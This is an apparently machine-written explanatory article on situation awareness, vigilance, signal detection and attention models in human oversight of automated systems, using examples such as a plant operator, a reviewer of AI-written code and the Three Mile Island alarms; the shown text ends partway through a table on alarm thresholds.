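# Situation awareness and attention allocation in human oversight of automated systems

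## What a human overseer must know and attend to

Human oversight of an automated system means watching it perform a task, judging whether it performs well, and stepping in when it does not. Pilots do this with autopilots, control-room staff with power plants, radiologists with software that reads scans, and programmers with AI-written code. Oversight depends on situation awareness, which is a grasp of what is happening and where it is heading, and on attention allocation, which is how a person divides limited time for looking and thinking among the things they could examine. Psychologists and engineers have studied these abilities since the 1940s, first in radar operators and lately in people who check the work of AI.

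An operator in a chemical plant's control room takes over when the software, after holding the plant steady for three hours, meets a condition it cannot handle. She has little time to work out what state the process is in, because it keeps moving and the plant may get worse with every minute she spends. At a software company, a reviewer must accept or reject a change that an AI system has finished making to the company's code. The code stays the same while he reads, but he did not watch the system make the change, the code looks competent whether or not it is correct, and he has too many other changes to review.

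### Supervisory control and human oversight

The operator's job is a standard example of supervisory control, in which a machine performs the task and a person monitors it and steps in when needed. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, defined the term more strictly in 1992. In his definition, the person programs a computer from time to time and continually receives information from it, while the computer closes the control loop, meaning it measures and corrects the process without waiting for the person.

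Supervisory control is a way of dividing up any kind of work, while human oversight specifically aims to reduce risk. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition, developed from a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, of oversight of an AI system as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using the system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. Because oversight must be deliberate, an organisation has to give somebody the job and train that person for it; a colleague who happens to notice an error is not an overseer. The definition covers slow, considered decisions as well as urgent ones, so it includes reviewers as well as operators.

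Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) likewise counts oversight as effective only if the person's involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Signing every output does not meet this standard if the same outputs would have gone out without the signature.

Gaube and colleagues describe three ways oversight can meet the standard, ranked from least to most demanding. In handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, as the operator does. In error detection, the person identifies inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it, as the reviewer does. In synergy, the person overrides wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone so reliably that person and system together do better than either would alone. A reviewer can succeed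 at error detection and still fail at synergy. If he stops five faulty changes but introduces faults into twenty sound ones by trying to repair them, he has added more errors than he removed.

An overseer must be able to act on a problem as well as see it. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the Dagstuhl seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, lists four conditions for effective oversight: epistemic access (the overseer can find out what matters), causal power (the overseer can change what happens), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. In the same report, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg distinguishes approving a system's outputs, or being "in the loop", from monitoring a process with the option to intervene, or being "on the loop". The reviewer is in the loop, while the operator was on the loop until she took over.

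The EU AI Act's rule on oversight, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply it in a form that lets overseers understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, and remain aware of their own possible tendency to over-rely on its output. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, this requirement was postponed by 16 months for stand-alone high-risk systems and takes effect on 2 December 2027.

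### The three levels of situation awareness

Research on cockpits and control rooms describes more exactly what an overseer has to know. In 1988, the engineer Mica Endsley defined situation awareness as having three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. She later developed this definition into a full theory.

Suppose the operator is checking a storage tank. At the first level, she perceives that the tank is 80 per cent full, that the level is rising by two percentage points a minute, and that the outlet valve is shut. At the second, she understands that the software is still pumping liquid in although none can leave, so the automatic level control has failed. At the third, she projects that the tank will overflow in ten minutes. She could go wrong at any level. She might never look at the valve, or she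 might see that it is shut and attribute this to planned maintenance. She might understand the fault but wrongly assume that she has an hour before the tank overflows.

The levels also apply to a finished document, though less obviously. A reviewer reads an AI-written change meant to speed up a web page where customers view their invoices. He perceives that the program now looks for each invoice in a shared cache, a temporary store for quick reuse, before checking the customer's permission. He understands that anyone who requests an invoice already in the cache will get it without a permission check. He projects that after release customers will be able to open one another's invoices, and that the existing tests will not reveal this because each uses a single customer. The fault lies in how the new lines fit with the old ones, not in any single new line, so a reviewer who reads only the new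 lines can perceive all of them without understanding their effect.

Initial situation awareness is the first picture a person builds when joining a task already under way, at a shift change, a takeover or the start of a case review. The operator and the reviewer both start with little or no picture of the case. The operator has to build one while the plant runs, and the reviewer has to build a new one for every change under review.

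### Why attention must be rationed

Nobody can examine everything at this depth. Suppose a reviewer receives 1,000 automated outputs in a day, of which 10 are bad. An eight-hour day leaves about 29 seconds for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, the reviewer can check only 96 outputs, and a random selection of 96 will include, on average, about one of the 10 bad ones. To catch more, the reviewer has to select outputs that are more likely to be bad.

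Attention is also limited within a single case, since the operator has dozens of displays and can read only one at a time. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009) describe a model in NASA's simulation software that predicts where an operator will look from four properties of each area: its salience (how strongly it stands out), the effort of looking there, expectancy (how likely it is to show something new) and its value to the task. Salience and effort may be unrelated to importance, so a flashing light on a trivial fault can draw the operator's eye from a vital reading three screens away.

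Designers therefore add risk signals, which are cues such as alarms, flags or risk scores that mark an event or output as more likely to be wrong or harmful. For AI systems, Gaube and colleagues mention valid confidence estimates, violations of a field's rules, disagreement with a sound external benchmark, departures from the usual distribution of outputs, and signs that the system is operating in conditions unlike those it was trained in. A signal helps only if it reaches the overseer in time and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Logs and alerts make signals available, and a clearer display makes them easier to notice, but interpreting them correctly takes training and feedback on past outcomes.

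### Monitoring as signal detection

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed that signal detection theory could describe how overseers find inaccurate and unfair outputs. Gaube and colleagues build this idea into their framework. The theory is a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions based on imperfect evidence. In oversight, the "signal" is a bad output, and "yes" means treating an output as bad.

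Each decision then has one of four results. A hit is a bad output that the reviewer treats as bad, and a miss is a bad output that he passes as good. A false alarm is a good output that he treats as bad, and a correct rejection is a good output that he passes. The last term can be confusing because he rejects the suspicion, not the output. The hit rate is the share of bad outputs that he catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of good outputs that he treats as bad. The base rate is the share of all outputs that are bad, which is 1 per cent in the example.

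The theory, as Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, explains it, treats evidence as a matter of degree. Applied to the reviewer, this means that every output leaves him with some strength of suspicion. Bad outputs look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, because some good outputs look odd and some bad ones look fine. So he needs a decision threshold, the strength of suspicion above which he treats an output as bad. Sensitivity is a separate matter: it is how far apart the two groups lie for him, in standard deviations. (In medicine "sensitivity" means the hit rate, which is something else.) Its symbol is d′, and the formula is

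d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a rate into its position on a standard bell curve.

Wixted compares two imaginary people who both have a d′ of 2.0. One has a hit rate of 84 per cent and a false alarm rate of 16 per cent, and the other has rates of 98 and 50 per cent. They differ only in their thresholds. A threshold as strict as the second person's is lenient would give rates of about 50 and 2 per cent. For the 1,000 outputs, these rates give the following average counts, shown with those of a reviewer who accepts everything for comparison.

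| Threshold for treating an output as bad | Bad outputs caught (of 10) | Bad outputs missed | Good outputs treated as bad (of 990) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.8 | 0.2 | 495 |
| Middle | 8.4 | 1.6 | 158 |
| High | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| None: accepts everything | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The reviewer tells bad from good equally well in the first three rows. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) point out in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* that, with sensitivity fixed, he cannot reduce misses without increasing false alarms. The last row shows why the share of correct decisions is a poor score for an overseer. The reviewer who accepts everything is right 99 per cent of the time, while the one with the middle threshold is right only 84 per cent of the time.

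The best threshold depends on the base rate and on how much harm each kind of error does. Lynn and colleagues calculate a threshold's expected value by weighting the value of each of the four possible outcomes by how often it occurs, then adding them up. If correct decisions do no harm and we ignore the reviewer's time, accepting everything is the best of the four policies as long as a miss does less than 4 times as much harm as a false alarm. The high threshold is best from there up to about 40 times, the middle one up to about 240 times, and the low one beyond that. Accepting everything may therefore be reasonable when a miss would let through a clumsy phrase in an internal memo, but the low threshold could easily be best when a miss would leak customers' invoices.

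False alarms can also wrongly implicate people. Benk (2026) applies the theory to an analyst who judges suspects in an AI-assisted system. With a lower threshold, the analyst confirms a suspect on less evidence and is more likely to make a false accusation, while a higher threshold might delay a critical intervention. Flags and alarms also have thresholds, and when only 1 per cent of outputs are bad, even a fairly accurate flag can mark mostly good ones.

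The theory fits oversight imperfectly. It assumes there is a fact about which outputs are bad, but people may disagree about whether a decision was fair. Some unfairness also appears only across many decisions, so Gaube and colleagues propose that some overseers work with aggregate data over days or weeks. Sensitivity is also hard to measure when errors are rare. With 10 bad outputs, one extra miss lowers the hit rate by ten percentage points, and d′ cannot be computed for a reviewer who catches all 10, because a rate of 100 per cent has no finite z-score. The standard correction that Wixted gives would replace that rate with 95 per cent. Outside an experiment, nobody even knows how many bad outputs the reviewer missed unless someone rechecks the accepted ones.

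### How awareness and attention depend on each other

Signal detection theory describes how a person makes a decision on evidence he already has, while situation awareness concerns how he came to look at that evidence. A reviewer who knows that invoices are private looks at the permission check early. When he finds the cache in front of it, he begins to see the change as one that affects who can read what, rather than as a speed improvement, so he opens the tests, which he might otherwise have skipped. In signal detection terms, his sensitivity has probably risen, because he is now gathering evidence that separates a bad change from a good one. His threshold may also have dropped, because he now expects a fault.

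Gaube and colleagues describe this dependence as a control loop. Overseers monitor the system, assess the risk against their goals, decide whether to intervene, and then monitor the effects. In their radiology example, an AI tool checks head CT scans for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. A radiologist detects a wrong output, judges that it endangers the patient, decides to override it and changes the report. She can also report a pattern of errors to a clinical safety officer, who follows trends over many patients, and the hospital may then suspend the tool for the affected uses. The officer can find a gradual decline in the tool's performance that is not visible in any single scan, but he depends on radiologists to notice individual wrong outputs.

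A mistaken picture of the system can also keep a person from looking at the evidence that would correct it. If the operator believes the outlet valve is shut for maintenance, she has no reason to look at it again. An alarm on the tank could draw her attention to something she had not planned to check, which is a major reason to have alarms. But an operator who trusts the alarm has less reason to check the tank while the alarm is silent, so if the alarm misses a fault, she will probably miss it too.

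## Vigilance and the division of attention, from 1948

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth accepted a commission to find out why British airmen watching airborne radar were missing German submarines. Their job looked easy because they only had to watch a screen and report what appeared on it. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts this episode and gives Mackworth's definition of vigilance, the ability he went on to study. He defined it as a psychological readiness to perceive and respond that, unlike attention, need not be conscious.

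Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job, the Clock Test. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes a six-inch pointer that moved round a plain white face in equal steps, one each second, and occasionally skipped a step. Participants had to report the skips. There were 12 in 20 minutes, or in roughly 1,200 movements, the same 1 per cent base rate as the reviewer's 10 bad outputs in 1,000. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break.

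Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, reported that participants missed about 15 per cent of the skips in the first half-hour and a little over a quarter in each half-hour after that. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement. A break after the first half-hour restored performance completely. In another condition, participants also had to listen for a telephone call during a two-hour watch. Waiting for the call made their detection worse overall, but it improved sharply when the call came after an hour with a message to try harder. According to Shalev, performance did not change when participants were warned that skips would become more frequent while an aircraft on a second display crossed a danger zone.

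The decrement is real, but its size varies. *Predicting Human Performance III* (Teichner, 1972) compared 37 studies in which people watched for one simple visual signal and knew roughly where it would appear but not when. The loss was small for stationary signals, such as a spot of light, and nearly all of it occurred within about 35 minutes. It was larger for moving signals like Mackworth's pointer, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. He was also scathing about the research. Most studies gave participants little practice, and few measured how well they could detect the signal before the watch began, so the size of the loss is often unclear. Many reported results in blocks of 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the steepest part of the fall.

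People also respond more slowly as a watch goes on. *The vigilance decrement*, a review of the subject's first 75 years, mentions a watch of 40 to 50 minutes in which detection times lengthened until an interruption shortened them. An operator who notices a fault late may have no time left to deal with it.

### Why detection falls

According to resource theories, watching is hard work because the watcher has to compare each movement of the pointer with a remembered standard, once a second without a pause, which uses up mental capacity faster than it recovers. According to underload theories, the task is so dull that the watcher's thoughts wander and he misses skips. A third possibility is that he can tell a skip from an ordinary step as well as ever, but after half an hour he has learned that skips are rare and raised his decision threshold, so he needs more evidence before reporting one.

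These accounts make different predictions. If the threshold has risen, hits and false alarms should fall together while sensitivity (d′) stays the same. If capacity has run down, sensitivity should fall, especially on demanding tasks. Mind-wandering should also lower measured sensitivity, but most on undemanding tasks, and making the watch more interesting should help.

Early studies that counted false alarms favoured the threshold account. Teichner reports that false alarms fell along with detections in these studies, and that d′ tended to stay constant. It dropped only when the task required people to look very frequently, such as at rapidly alternating pointers, which is where a resource theory would predict a loss. But watchers in these experiments make hardly any false alarms, so estimates of d′ can be badly wrong.

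When false alarms are rare, a single watcher's record on the Clock Test cannot show whether a fall in his hit rate reflects a higher threshold for responding or a loss of sensitivity. Suppose his hit rate falls from 80 to 65 per cent, and he began with one false alarm per 1,000 ordinary steps. If his sensitivity has not changed, his false alarm rate must have fallen to about 0.2 per 1,000. A 20-minute spell contains 1,188 ordinary steps, so he would raise about one false alarm at the original rate and probably none at the lower rate. Teichner concluded that signal detection theory did not suit vigilance data and excluded its measures from his analysis.

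A pure resource theory has trouble explaining the effect of the telephone message, since a few words of encouragement should not restore an exhausted capacity. It also has trouble with an observation that Teichner takes from an earlier review, that people tend to show less decline when they watch more complex displays, with several targets or with distracting elements. Both findings fit underload better. The full recovery after a break fits every theory, because rest can restore capacity, relieve boredom or reset expectations. Probably all three processes occur, in proportions that depend on the task. The cause matters in practice because breaks are the obvious remedy for depletion and more varied work is the obvious remedy for boredom, while a raised threshold calls for changing what the watcher expects to find or the consequences of a miss for him.

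Car makers faced a version of this problem when they began to sell vehicles that steer and brake for themselves but still need a driver to supervise. Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, compared seven such systems on sale in about 2017. Most inferred the driver's attention from the steering wheel, and only the General Motors system used a driver-facing camera. Tesla's system had the longest series of warnings, which began with a message to hold the wheel and escalated over 37 seconds to repeated beeps, a gradual loss of speed and flashing hazard lights. A hand on the wheel is weak evidence that the driver is watching the road, as is a click on "approve" that a reviewer has read the change.

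Cabrall and colleagues surveyed the wider research on automation and found that fewer than about 5 per cent of studies recommended avoiding the supervisory role altogether. Around half recommended reducing it, for example by shortening the time people spend supervising, which is the remedy that Mackworth's results support most directly. Roughly 70 per cent or more proposed better support for the supervisor's thinking or better use of cues from the surroundings.

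The Clock Test resembles the plant operator's work more closely than the reviewer's. A skip lasts only a second, whereas a faulty change to a program stays on the screen, and a reviewer who notices that his mind has wandered can read it again. Long sessions still affect him, and detection also falls over long runs of permission prompts from AI agents, as a later section describes. He also has a difficulty that breaks will not fix, which is that nearly everything he examines is fine.

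### When bad cases are rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked observers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images, as a baggage screener looks for weapons. Observers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. This rise in the miss rate as targets become rarer is called the prevalence effect. If these rates carried over to the reviewer with 1,000 outputs, he would miss an average of three of the 10 bad ones, compared with 0.7 if the same 10 were among only 20 outputs.

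As targets become rarer, observers answer "nothing there" more quickly, sometimes before they could reasonably have finished looking. Wolfe and colleagues (2007), in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, found that low prevalence mainly changed observers' threshold for reporting a target. Observers missed more targets but raised fewer false alarms, and their sensitivity did not change.

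Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that many of the misses were slips of the hand by people who had fallen into a rhythm of pressing "no". When they let observers correct their previous answer, the effect largely disappeared. Wolfe's group then used harder images, closer to real X-rays of luggage, and observers still missed rare targets even when they could correct themselves. Slips therefore explain some of the effect, but probably less of it in searches outside the laboratory. An "undo" button would still be a simple precaution for anyone who approves outputs quickly.

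Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary work of a breast-screening practice over several months. The radiologists missed about 30 per cent of those cancers. When radiologists read the same cases in a session where half of the images showed cancer, they missed about 12 per cent.

A strict threshold can be right when bad cases are rare, as the earlier expected-value calculation implies. But the searcher's threshold seems to depend on how often he finds something, and it does not adjust enough for how serious a miss would be.

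### Planted test cases

Airports address the problem by making threats seem more common than they are. In threat image projection, software inserts a fictitious image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray picture of a real passenger's bag. The screener responds as they would to any other bag. If they report the threat, the system then reveals that it was fictitious, and if they don't, it notifies them that they missed one.

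The best support for the idea comes from the 2007 laboratory experiments, in which Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways of getting observers to lower their threshold. Most failed, but short retraining periods with frequent targets and full feedback worked. Observers then kept the better threshold through periods when targets were rare and feedback was absent. Airport practice differs because it scatters the fictitious threats through the shift. Improved scores on fictitious images show that screeners have become better at finding those images, but evidence that the practice improves the detection of real weapons is necessarily indirect, because real weapons are few and nobody can count the ones that screeners miss.

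Planting 100 bad outputs among the reviewer's 1,000 would give him 110 bad ones in 1,100, a base rate of 10 per cent. If planted cases worked as well as real ones and the 2005 rates applied, he would miss 1.6 of the 10 real bad outputs instead of 3. But he would have 100 more outputs to read, and with a lower threshold he would raise more false alarms on the 990 good ones.

Planted cases also provide a known set of bad outputs for measuring the reviewer's hit rate, which ordinary review lacks. If he misses 16 of the 100, his organisation can estimate how many real ones he lets through. The estimate holds only for faults like the planted ones. A reviewer who learns to recognise the artificial cases will score well on them without getting better at catching real faults. Somebody also has to make sure that any planted faults he misses are not released.

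### How often to look at each source

The watcher described so far had one thing to look at, but an operator has dozens. Researchers began by recording what operators do. Around 1950, Paul Fitts and colleagues filmed the eyes of 40 pilots during landings. They took the number of looks at an instrument as a measure of its importance, and the length of each look as a measure of how hard it was to read.

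In 1964, the American psychologist John Senders proposed that how often people look at an instrument might depend simply on how fast it changes. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018) explain his reasoning in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*. A signal's bandwidth, W, is the highest frequency it contains, measured in hertz (cycles per second). By a theorem from communications engineering, reconstructing a signal from separate samples requires at least 2W samples a second. With fewer, the signal can rise and fall undetected between samples. An ideal observer should therefore look at each instrument 2W times a second.

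Suppose the plant operator has three instruments. The tank level has a bandwidth of 0.05 Hz, the pressure 0.2 Hz and the flow 0.5 Hz. By Senders' rule she should look at the level 0.1 times a second, the pressure 0.4 times and the flow once, a total of 1.5 looks a second. If each look takes 0.4 seconds, roughly the shortest that people manage in working conditions, monitoring occupies 60 per cent of her time. Another instrument as fast as the flow would take up the remaining 40 per cent, leaving her no time to write anything down or answer the telephone.

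Senders tested the rule on a handful of undergraduates, who watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. The best-fitting line for how often they looked at a dial was 0.05 + 2.44W looks a second, where W is bandwidth. The correlation was .98, and the slope was slightly steeper than the 2 he had predicted. Neville Moray later suggested that Fitts might have misread his pilots, who had perhaps looked often at certain instruments because the needles moved fast and not because the instruments mattered more. Nobody could check, because Fitts had not recorded the needle positions.

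With six dials, two of them very slow, the fit was still a straight line, but it was now 0.18 + 0.61W. That means a look about every 5 seconds at the slowest dial (0.03 Hz), when one every 17 would have been enough, and about half the required looks at the fastest (0.48 Hz). Senders thought that his observers forgot the state of the slow dials and looked again to refresh their memory, which left less time for the fast ones. Another suggestion was that people can read a pointer's speed as well as its position, which would halve the looks they need. But this would apply equally to four dials and to six, so it cannot explain why the two slopes differ.

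Eisma and colleagues were the first to repeat the six-dial experiment, with 86 students and a modern eye tracker. Their results closely matched the old ones and included details that Senders had lacked the equipment to record. The students looked at the dials at irregular intervals. They were two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its pointer was close to the limit as when it was 45 degrees away, and they were more likely to look when a pointer was moving fast. Layout also affected the slope, which was 1.00 when the fast dials were in the middle of the display and 0.44 when they were at the edges, where looking at them required longer eye movements.

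The students caught only about half of all crossings, counting a key press within half a second as a catch. They caught 31 per cent on the slowest dial and at least 47 per cent on each of the others, even though they looked at the slowest dial more often than Senders' rule requires. The rule concerns how often someone must look to reconstruct a signal, which is a different task from responding at the moment of a rare crossing.

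*Expectancy or Salience?* (Eisma, Bakay and de Winter, 2023) tested how people choose which dial to look at next when they can see only one clearly at a time. It repeated the task with 33 students and, in half of the trials, blanked out everything except a small circle around the point where the student was looking. With this restricted view, the slope fell from 0.47 to 0.095, the share of crossings the students caught fell from 47 to 31 per cent, and they looked at each dial for longer. Much of what looked like learned knowledge of each dial's bandwidth was therefore a response to movement in peripheral vision. The students did learn something, since even with the restricted view they shifted towards the faster dials within each one-minute trial. They had far less practice than Senders' observers, however, so the experiment does not rule out that experienced operators rely more on expectation.

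A reviewer of finished work has no such movement at the edge of his vision to alert him when, for example, a permission check stops working. He is more like the students with the small window, and has to decide where to look using memory, habit and any cues the designers have added.

### The SEEV model

Senders' dials were all equally important, but real instruments seldom are, so later models took differences in importance into account. In 1966 Jaime Carbonell treated instruments as customers in a queue. Whenever an operator looks at one instrument, she risks missing a problem on the others. The risk for each depends on how serious it would be to miss a problem there and how likely it is that one has arisen, which increases with the time since she last looked. In 1970 Thomas Sheridan described the same choice in terms of what the operator gains by looking, and other researchers added the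 effort of looking.

Christopher Wickens, an engineering psychologist who studied pilots, combined these strands with salience in the SEEV model (salience, effort, expectancy, value). The previous section introduced the four terms. In the version that Gore and colleagues built into NASA's simulation software, the formula for the attraction of an area is

P = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V,

where the capitals are the area's properties and the small letters are weights. Effort carries a minus sign because it discourages a look. The software calculates it as the angle between the area and the point where the person is looking, up to a maximum at 90 degrees. An analyst rates expectancy as none, low, moderate or high (0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1), with the rate at which the area changes standing in for what the person expects. To get an area's value, the analyst multiplies the importance of each task by the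 area's relevance to it, and adds up the products.

For example, the reviewer of the invoice change has four panes to consult: the changed lines, the AI system's own summary, the test results, and the existing permission code, which he has to open separately. His two tasks are preventing leaks (importance 0.8) and confirming that the page is faster (0.2). The permission code has a relevance of 0.5 to preventing leaks and 0 to confirming speed, so its value is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. These figures and the others in the table are invented. All weights are set to 1, and salience is on a scale from 0 to 1. Each pane's share of his looks is its score divided by the total of all four scores.

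| Pane | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Score | Share of looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed lines | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 1.52 | 45% |
| AI system's summary | 0.50 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 1.23 | 36% |
| Test results | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 16% |
| Permission code | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 3% |

The pane with the highest value, the permission code, gets the fewest looks. The code hardly ever changes, so he expects nothing new there. It also does not stand out and takes effort to reach. The summary gets more than a third of his looks, although it is nearly worthless for finding a leak.

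Researchers disagree about how to combine expectancy and value. Byrne and Kirlik (2004), in *Integrated Modeling of Cognition and the Information Environment*, multiply the two in a version of SEEV. The product is an expected value, the chance of finding something times its worth, so it arguably describes where a person ought to look. But an expectancy of zero cancels any value, however large. The permission code would score −0.30, and the reviewer would never open it.

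Byrne and Kirlik tested whether adding or multiplying expectancy and value better predicts where people look. They had 15 students watch four gauges for an hour a day over five days. The gauges had different bandwidths, and each had 1, 2, 4 or 8 points at stake. Adding predicted the students' looks better than multiplying. The experiment also separated how fast a gauge moves from how often it goes out of range, which Senders had not distinguished. How closely the two were linked affected how quickly students learned the task and how they spread their looks. This suggests that they used movement as a clue that a gauge might go out of range, rather than tracking it for its own sake. The result is suggestive at best, because each condition had only five students.

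In the flight experiments that Byrne and Kirlik review, SEEV's expectancy and value terms alone accounted for about 80 to 95 per cent of the variation in how trained pilots divided their looking. *Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual Workspaces* (Steelman, McCarley and colleagues, 2017) reports that SEEV also performed well in laboratory monitoring, whether people had one task or several. These tests measured how people divide their looking over minutes of routine work, so they are weaker evidence of whether a person will notice when something goes wrong.

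People also have to choose between whole tasks, such as finishing one case or opening the next. Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria (2015), in *Discrete task switching in overload*, extended the model to these choices and pooled experiments on them. People stayed with their current task about 60 per cent of the time and chose the easier of two tasks 63 per cent of the time. Most of the data come from choices made within about a second, so the figures may not apply to someone working through a queue of reviews over an afternoon. If they do, reviewers will tend to put off difficult cases until they are tired.

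### Noticing what nobody expects

N-SEEV, the successor to SEEV, adds noticing (the N). A simulated eye moves around a cockpit according to SEEV, and at some moment an event appears. If the eye does not land on the event within 7.5 seconds, the model counts a miss. Repeating the simulation 1,000 times gives a predicted miss rate.

Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, collected 25 studies in which pilots in realistic simulators faced unexpected events, such as another aircraft on the runway or a warning light. Pilots missed 48 per cent of first events, when nothing had yet gone wrong, and 29 per cent of later events, after an earlier failure had shown them that something could.

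That difference came entirely from events outside the window, where pilots missed 50 per cent of first events and 23 per cent of later ones. On the instrument panel they missed 41 per cent of both, which surprised the researchers. Part of the gap outside the window may have arisen because more of the first-event studies used a "highway in the sky", a display that draws the flight path as a tunnel for the pilot to follow. The display keeps pilots' eyes inside the cockpit, and they missed 55 per cent of first events outside when using it, compared with 33 per cent without it.

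The model's predictions correlated with the observed miss rates at r = .73. It predicted all six miss rates to within 14 percentage points and four of them to within 7. These results are encouraging, but the correlation rests on only six conditions, and chance alone would produce one at least that strong, in either direction, about one time in ten. The researchers had no firm basis for the 7.5-second limit except that it best fit both an earlier experiment and these same data. The model also underestimated how much the miss rate rises for a first event. Wickens and colleagues suggest that the highway display may be responsible, or that going from never expecting an event to expecting it occasionally may differ in kind from any later change in expectation.

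The second suggestion is the uncomfortable one for someone who checks automated work. A reviewer will look for an AI system breaking a permission check once he has seen it happen, but until then he may miss it, like the pilots who missed half of what appeared outside the window.

### Why expectancy leads to neglect of the rare event

SEEV measures expectancy by how often a source changes, so a source that has never changed scores zero. Only value and salience can then attract attention, and a quiet, unlit source has no salience. If the model multiplies expectancy by value, the product is zero however high the value. SEEV therefore predicts that operators will give the least attention to a source that is almost always normal, even when a departure from normal would be disastrous.

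Senders' rule has the same problem, because bandwidth measures how often a source changes, not how quickly a change does harm. If we treat the outlet valve on the operator's tank, crudely, as a signal that goes through one cycle a year, two looks a year would be enough to reconstruct its history. But the tank overflows ten minutes after the valve shuts at the wrong moment, so to prevent a spill she must look at least every ten minutes, about 26,000 times as often.

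Reliability makes this worse. People base their expectations on experience, so each month without a fault lowers expectancy further, and the system that fails least often gets the least scrutiny. Researchers on complacency disagree about whether an overseer who looks less at such a system is making an error or sensibly attending to other things.

The formula shows what a designer could change. In the reviewer's table, placing the permission code beside the changed lines would remove the effort of reaching it and raise its share of looks from 3 to 11 per cent. Planting occasional faults that only the permission code reveals would raise its expectancy from none to low and its share to about 12 per cent. A bright flag on that pane, with a salience of 1, would raise the share to 25 per cent. With these invented figures, the flag has the largest effect, but it would draw the reviewer's eye just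 as strongly when it was wrong.

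## Alarms and graded warnings as guides to attention, from 1979

An alarm can draw an operator's attention to a source she has stopped watching, but only if she can pick it out from the other alarms. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania could not do this on 28 March 1979, when a relief valve on one of the reactors stuck open and cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes. A light on the control panel showed that the power used to open the valve was off, so the operators assumed the valve had shut. They also cut back the emergency cooling, which would have kept the accident minor if they had left it running.

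The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes and that the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The alarm printer fell more than two hours behind. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," operator Craig Faust told investigators. A shift supervisor testified to the Commission that even before the accident, at least 52 alarms had always been lit, so nobody could treat a lit alarm as a sign that something was wrong.

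The operators mainly lacked understanding, the second level of situation awareness. The panel showed the pressure and temperature of the cooling water, but nothing showed directly that the water was turning to steam at this combination. A hundred alarms indicated separate facts without showing how they were connected.

Besides the control room, the Commission blamed poor training, confusing procedures and a warning that never reached the operators. Thirteen months earlier, an engineer at the reactor's supplier had noticed operators making the same mistake in another accident and had urged the company to send out clear instructions. The accident therefore cannot show how much a better alarm system alone would have helped, although the commissioners agreed that a few fairly cheap control room improvements would have made the accident much easier to manage.

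### Alarm and person as two detectors

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, argued that an alarm should be judged together with the person who monitors it, rather than by its own hits and false alarms, as engineers usually did. In a cockpit or control room, the alarm screens everything, and the person then examines the evidence and confirms or rejects each alarm. They modelled the pair as two detectors, each with its own sensitivity and threshold. The two detectors receive noisy, partly correlated evidence, so whatever misleads the alarm is somewhat more likely to mislead the person too.

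Sorkin and Woods's analysis showed that the best threshold for the alarm alone is not the best for the alarm and operator together. Performance depends heavily on how the threshold interacts with the operator's way of monitoring, which changes with workload. They concluded that designers could make large gains by setting the alarm to suit the operator's workload.

The reviewer's day shows how this can happen. He has 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are bad, and now he also has a flag with a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false alarm rate of 10 per cent. The flag marks 9 of the 10 bad outputs and 99 of the 990 good ones, or 108 in all. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are truly bad, is

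hits ÷ (hits + false alarms) = 9 ÷ 108, or about 8 per cent.

This is a sensitive flag, with a d′ of about 2.6. Most of the outputs it marks are good only because good outputs outnumber bad ones 99 to 1. The absence of a flag is much more reliable. Of the 892 unflagged outputs, 891 are good, which gives a negative predictive value of 99.9 per cent.

The reviewer has time for 96 five-minute checks, too few to cover all 108 flagged outputs. The table shows what happens when a designer moves the flag's threshold. It assumes that the reviewer takes flagged outputs in random order and that a full check always gives the right answer.

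| Flag's hit rate | Outputs flagged | Positive predictive value | Bad outputs flagged (of 10) | Bad outputs found in 96 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 187 | 5% | 9.5 | 4.9 |
| 90% | 108 | 8% | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| 88% | 91 | 10% | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 80% | 50 | 16% | 8.0 | 8.0 |

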